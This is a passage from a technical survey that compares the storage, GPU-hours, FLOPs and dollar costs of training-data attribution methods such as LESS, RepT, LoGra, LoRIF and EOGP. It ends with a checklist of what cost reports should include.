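| TracIn (LN) | 8.0 MB, 0.52 h | 31.3 MB, 5.14 h | 25.1 GB, out of memory |
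| RapidIn | 125 KB, 2.05 h | 125 KB, 10.78 h | 125 KB, 193 h |
| LESS | 32 KB, 0.56 h | 32 KB, 4.76 h | 32 KB, 140 h |
| RepT | 14 KB, 0.37 h | 64 KB, 4.97 h | 14 KB, 0.43 h |

These sizes are consistent with the size of one stored vector. The entries for TracIn (LN) match the size of uncompressed gradients, and the 8,192 numbers that LESS keeps take 32 KB at four bytes each. The sizes cannot be GPU memory, because the weights of a 7B model alone take about 14 GB.

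"Out of memory", however, refers to the GPU. The entry for TracIn (LN) under full fine-tuning reports both a vector size of 25.1 GB and a run that failed because the GPU ran out of memory. A dot product needs only two gradients at a time. The team's GPU had 96 GB, enough for the model's 16-bit weights and two full gradients (together about 65 GB), so the failure may have depended on how many gradients the code kept on the GPU at once.

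The reported sizes also suggest that the methods used different numerical precision. RapidIn stores 65,536 numbers in 125 KB, or about two bytes per number, while LESS uses four. RepT's signature for Llama-2-7B consists of two vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which would take 16 KB at two bytes per number or 32 KB at four, but the table lists 14 KB. That size would be correct for Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, at two bytes per number. RepT's 64 KB for the 70B model is consistent with four bytes per number. If both methods used four bytes per number on both models, RepT would need as much storage as LESS on the 7B model and twice as much on the 70B model.

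In Li and colleagues' own figures for the 70B model, RepT uses more storage than LESS (64 KB against 32 KB) and takes longer (4.97 hours against 4.76), although they describe it as having the lowest memory use and the fastest processing. The 4% difference in time is too small to matter without repeated runs. The storage figure covers only the signature. To trace individual words, RepT also needs the gradient at every token of the response, which takes about 3 MB for a 200-token response on the 7B model at four bytes per number.

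RepT's large speed advantage is under full fine-tuning, where it takes 0.43 hours and LESS takes 140. If these times cover the 5,000 training examples, RepT takes about 0.3 seconds per example and LESS takes 100. One likely reason is random projection, in which LESS compresses a full gradient to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. That matrix has about 55 trillion entries, compared with 17 billion for the LoRA gradient. Taking the gradients from a separate LoRA copy of the model would avoid most of that work, but training the copy would take time.

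### Storage for a whole dataset

The size of one vector means little without the number of examples. The table gives the product of the two for the RepT training set and for a dataset as large as the OLMo 2 preference data.

| Stored vector | One example | 5,000 examples | 378,341 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS projection | 32 KB | 0.16 GB | 12 GB |
| RapidIn projection | 125 KB | 0.6 GB | 47 GB |
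| LoRA gradient, 7B | 8.0 MB | 40 GB | 3 TB |
| Full gradient, 7B | 25.1 GB | 125 TB | 9,500 TB |

A laptop could hold the LESS projections for either dataset, but even 5,000 full gradients would need a large storage system. A method can instead recompute each training gradient when a query arrives, which saves storage but makes queries slower.

There is also a way to store a gradient exactly in less space. For each layer, Liu and colleagues can keep the inputs and output gradients of all $T$ tokens instead of the finished gradient matrix. With $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, this takes less space when

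$$T < \frac{N_i N_o}{N_i + N_o}$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is 2,048 tokens, and an example of 200 tokens needs about a tenth of the space. But comparing two examples in this form requires comparing every pair of tokens, so the time grows with the square of their length. The dattri-LLM library estimates the number of operations for each layer and uses the form that needs fewer. Memory and running time measured on short instructions therefore don't apply to long documents, and a report of them should give the length of the examples.

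### Smaller gradient stores

Most recent work on storage tries to make a compressed gradient smaller without losing accuracy. LoGra projects each layer's gradient to a small matrix. LoRIF approximates that matrix by the product of one column and one row, or a few of each, and stores only the columns and rows. The version that Reddy and colleagues used to search the Tulu 3 data stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. For a model with 112 weight matrices, at four bytes per number, the compressed gradients of the 939,343 examples would take about 27 GB instead of 431 GB.

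*LoRIF* reports storage, query time and accuracy together. The table shows some of its results on GPT2-small with about 232,000 training examples. The times are for a batch of 487 queries, and accuracy is the LDS from retraining on random subsets.

| Method | Storage | Time per batch | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | 0.33 GiB | 0.15 s | 0.010 |
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 h | 0.394 |
| LoGra, small | 35.9 GiB | 16.4 s | 0.137 |
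| LoGra, medium | 143.7 GiB | 56.3 s | 0.214 |
| LoGra, large | 574.9 GiB | 211.1 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, small | 4.1 GiB | 2.93 s | 0.139 |
| LoRIF, medium | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 s | 0.207 |
| LoRIF, large | 511.0 GiB | 287.1 s | 0.343 |

EK-FAC has the highest LDS and needs little storage, but it recomputes the training gradients for every batch. LoGra's large store would save time on the first batch if it took less than about 20 hours to build. LoGra's accuracy rises steadily with its storage, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the storage setting. LoRIF saves the most at the lower settings. Its large version is more accurate than LoGra's and has a smaller store, but it takes longer per batch.

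Query times depend heavily on disk speed. LoGra takes 211 seconds and spends about 96% of that time loading gradients, which implies a read speed of about 2.8 GiB per second. With a hard drive that reads 0.2 GiB per second, it would take about 48 minutes. The time per query also depends on batch size. The average over 487 queries is 0.43 seconds, but a single query would still take more than three minutes because the computer has to load all the stored gradients regardless of batch size.

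On Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF needed 334 GiB and 223 seconds for 1,000 queries, compared with 1,815 GiB and 1,088 seconds for LoGra. It also had a higher tail-patch score (0.262 versus 0.177). These times exclude building the store, which requires computing a gradient for every training example. The LoRIF team acknowledges that this can still take a lot of computation, and shortened long sequences to reduce the amount.

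Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress gradients further with a method called EOGP. It works in three steps:

1. It uses EK-FAC to pick out the most important directions of each layer's gradient and to correct them for curvature.
2. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training gradients vary most, and keeps 2,048 numbers per layer in one of the published settings.
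3. It reduces each number to its sign, which takes one bit, and stores a single two-byte scale for the layer.

Each layer then takes 258 bytes per example. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that adds up to 115.6 KB per example, compared with 62.4 GB for an uncompressed gradient at two bytes per number.

The shared matrices need roughly 450 GB of storage for the whole model. The second step needs a matrix of about 1 GB for each layer, and 115.6 KB per example at 258 bytes per layer implies 448 layers, counting each weight matrix as a layer. The vectors for 5,000 examples would take only 0.6 GB. The shared matrices would take more space than the vectors for any dataset of fewer than about four million examples.

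Heo and colleagues report the two kinds of storage separately, which makes this calculation possible, and they do the same for time. Processing one example takes 0.247 seconds on a single B200 GPU, and fitting the matrices takes another 18.4 minutes, not counting the time to compute the gradients it uses. Processing 378,341 examples would take about 26 hours, so fitting would add only about 1%. With 5,000 examples, processing would take 21 minutes and fitting would nearly double the total.

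On GPT-2, EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than any competing compression method had with 1,536 KB. Retraining the larger models took too much compute, so Heo and colleagues instead measured how closely the compressed rankings agreed with those from EK-FAC. On GPT-2, agreement on the top 20 examples had a correlation of 0.95 with LDS across settings. But EK-FAC was not among the best methods at finding planted harm in DATE-LM, so a method that reproduced its ranking exactly would do no better. EOGP's compression still needs to be tested on harmful data.

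### GPU-hours

For the toxicity task in DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues report the hours each method took on A6000 GPUs.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad Dot | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Grad Sim | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| LESS | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| DataInf | 1 | 10 | no result |
| EK-FAC | 4 | 12 | no result |

EK-FAC takes three times as long on Llama-3.2-1B as fine-tuning the model did. DataInf is four times faster than EK-FAC on Pythia-1B but only slightly faster on Llama-3.2-1B. DataInf takes ten times as long on Llama-3.2-1B as on Pythia-1B, though the models are about the same size, which suggests that the implementation or the settings matter as much as the formula.

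The LESS times are for one checkpoint. With the original three checkpoints, LESS might take about 7.5 hours on Llama-3.2-1B, six times as long as Grad Sim. Readers would miss this difference if a paper reported the running time without the number of checkpoints.

The missing EK-FAC result at 8B also depends on the setup. If EK-FAC covers every weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, its curvature matrices take up to 100 GB at four bytes per number. An A6000 has 48 GB of memory, but a program could process the layers one at a time or spread them over several GPUs. Grosse and colleagues, who ran EK-FAC on much larger models, also compressed the query gradients so that one pass through the training data could serve many queries. A more useful entry than "does not scale" would give the memory limit, the batch size and the stage at which the run failed.

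### Counting operations

For choosing training data, Jiao and colleagues report costs as multiples of the FLOPs (arithmetic operations) needed to train on a random selection. Grad Sim has a multiple of 11 and Rep-Sim 4.3 in pre-training. These multiples depend on how much data the developer selects. If $c$ is the cost of scoring an example relative to training on it once, and $p$ is the number of training passes over selected examples divided by the size of the pool, then

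$$\text{multiple} = 1 + \frac{c}{p}$$

Grad Sim uses the same forward and backward pass as training, so $c = 1$. Rep-Sim uses only the forward pass, which is about a third of the work. The team selected 10% of the pool and trained on it once, so the total compute for scoring and training was 11 times the training compute with Grad Sim and 4.3 times with Rep-Sim. If they had selected half the pool, these multiples would have been 3 and 1.7, even though the scoring work would have been the same.

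Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) makes results comparable across hardware, but it predicts running time only roughly. By this count, scoring the pre-training pool with Grad Sim should take ten times as long as training. In practice, scoring took about 10 hours and training took 1.5, both on eight L40S GPUs, so the ratio was less than seven. FLOPs also leave out the time spent reading from disk, which takes up most of LoGra's query time.

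### Costs in dollars

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* gives the cost of ranking all 378,341 OLMo 2 preference pairs as $30 for activation differences, $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity judge. The $30 and $320 figures assume 12 and 128 hours on an H100 at $2.50 an hour. The study's own run with activation differences took 36 hours on a cheaper RTX 4090 and cost about $10, so a slower GPU can cost less overall.

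These figures cover only the ranking. To find the 150 prompts for their query, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 prompts and tested the models before and after DPO, with and without a formatting instruction, sampling 100 replies per prompt in each case. GPT-5-mini rated the resulting 3.2 million replies for toxicity. For its ranking, the toxicity judge rated only about 757,000 responses, two for each pair. If one rating cost the same in both cases, the ratings behind the query would have cost about $2,100, far more than any of the three rankings.

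LESS used the same 150 prompts, so it needs this preparation too. The toxicity judge does not, so it would be the cheapest of the three for a single dataset. The paper does say its method is cheaper only "once trained". If a developer reused the same query for other datasets, each new ranking would cost about $30 instead of $500, and the savings would cover the preparation by the fifth dataset. A smaller search for prompts might also have been enough.

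The $30, $320 and $500 figures do not include the cost of retraining the 40 models in the published results on altered preference data. Cleaning a dataset requires only one retraining run, but checking whether the ranking worked requires several more with randomly chosen examples removed.

### What to include in a cost report

A reader should be able to work out the cost for another dataset from the following:

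- the GPU model, the number of GPUs and their memory
- the model's size, its numerical precision and which weights the gradients cover
- the number of training examples and their lengths in tokens
- the number of checkpoints and the size of any projection
- peak GPU memory, measured during the run
- stored bytes per example, with their precision, and the size of all shared matrices
- preparation time, including any warm-up training and the search for queries
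- time for one query and for a full batch, with the batch size and disk speed
- the cause of any failed run and the memory limit at which it failed
- the price per GPU-hour or per call to an outside model, if the report gives costs in money

Accuracy should be reported from the same run as memory and running time. The RepT paper gives two conflicting P@100 scores for LESS on the 7B model with LoRA, so readers can't tell which score goes with the running time of 0.56 hours.

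A plot can show accuracy against running time. For Llama-3.2-1B in DATE-LM, the horizontal axis would show GPU-hours on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis would show AUPRC without distractors. Grad Dot and Grad Sim both take 1.25 GPU-hours, with AUPRCs of 0.550 and 0.686. LESS takes twice as long, at 2.5 GPU-hours, and its AUPRC of 0.695 is 0.009 higher than Grad Sim's. DataInf (10 GPU-hours, 0.552) and EK-FAC (12 GPU-hours, 0.609) would be to the right of Grad Sim and below it, because they take longer and have lower AUPRCs.

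DATE-LM's running times leave out Rep-Sim and the moderation classifiers, the strongest methods on this task. Their times have to be estimated, so the plot should show them with hollow markers. On another DATE-LM task, Rep-Sim took about 4 hours and the gradient methods about 9. At the same ratio, Rep-Sim would take roughly 0.6 hours here. Its AUPRC is 0.759, so it would be both faster and more accurate than every gradient method. WildGuard, with an AUPRC of 0.827, has about seven billion parameters, so its forward pass might take 3 to 4 hours. That would be longer than Grad Sim takes on this small model but probably shorter than it takes on the 8B one, and a developer could reuse WildGuard's scores for every later model trained on the same data.

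A second panel should show the scores with distractors, where LESS falls below Grad Sim (0.481 versus 0.510) despite its extra hour of running time. The choice of accuracy measure can change the ranking even more. Rep-Sim would be near the top of a plot of accuracy at finding planted harmful examples, but at the very bottom of a plot of accuracy at predicting retraining effects, because its LDS on GPT2-small was only 0.010.
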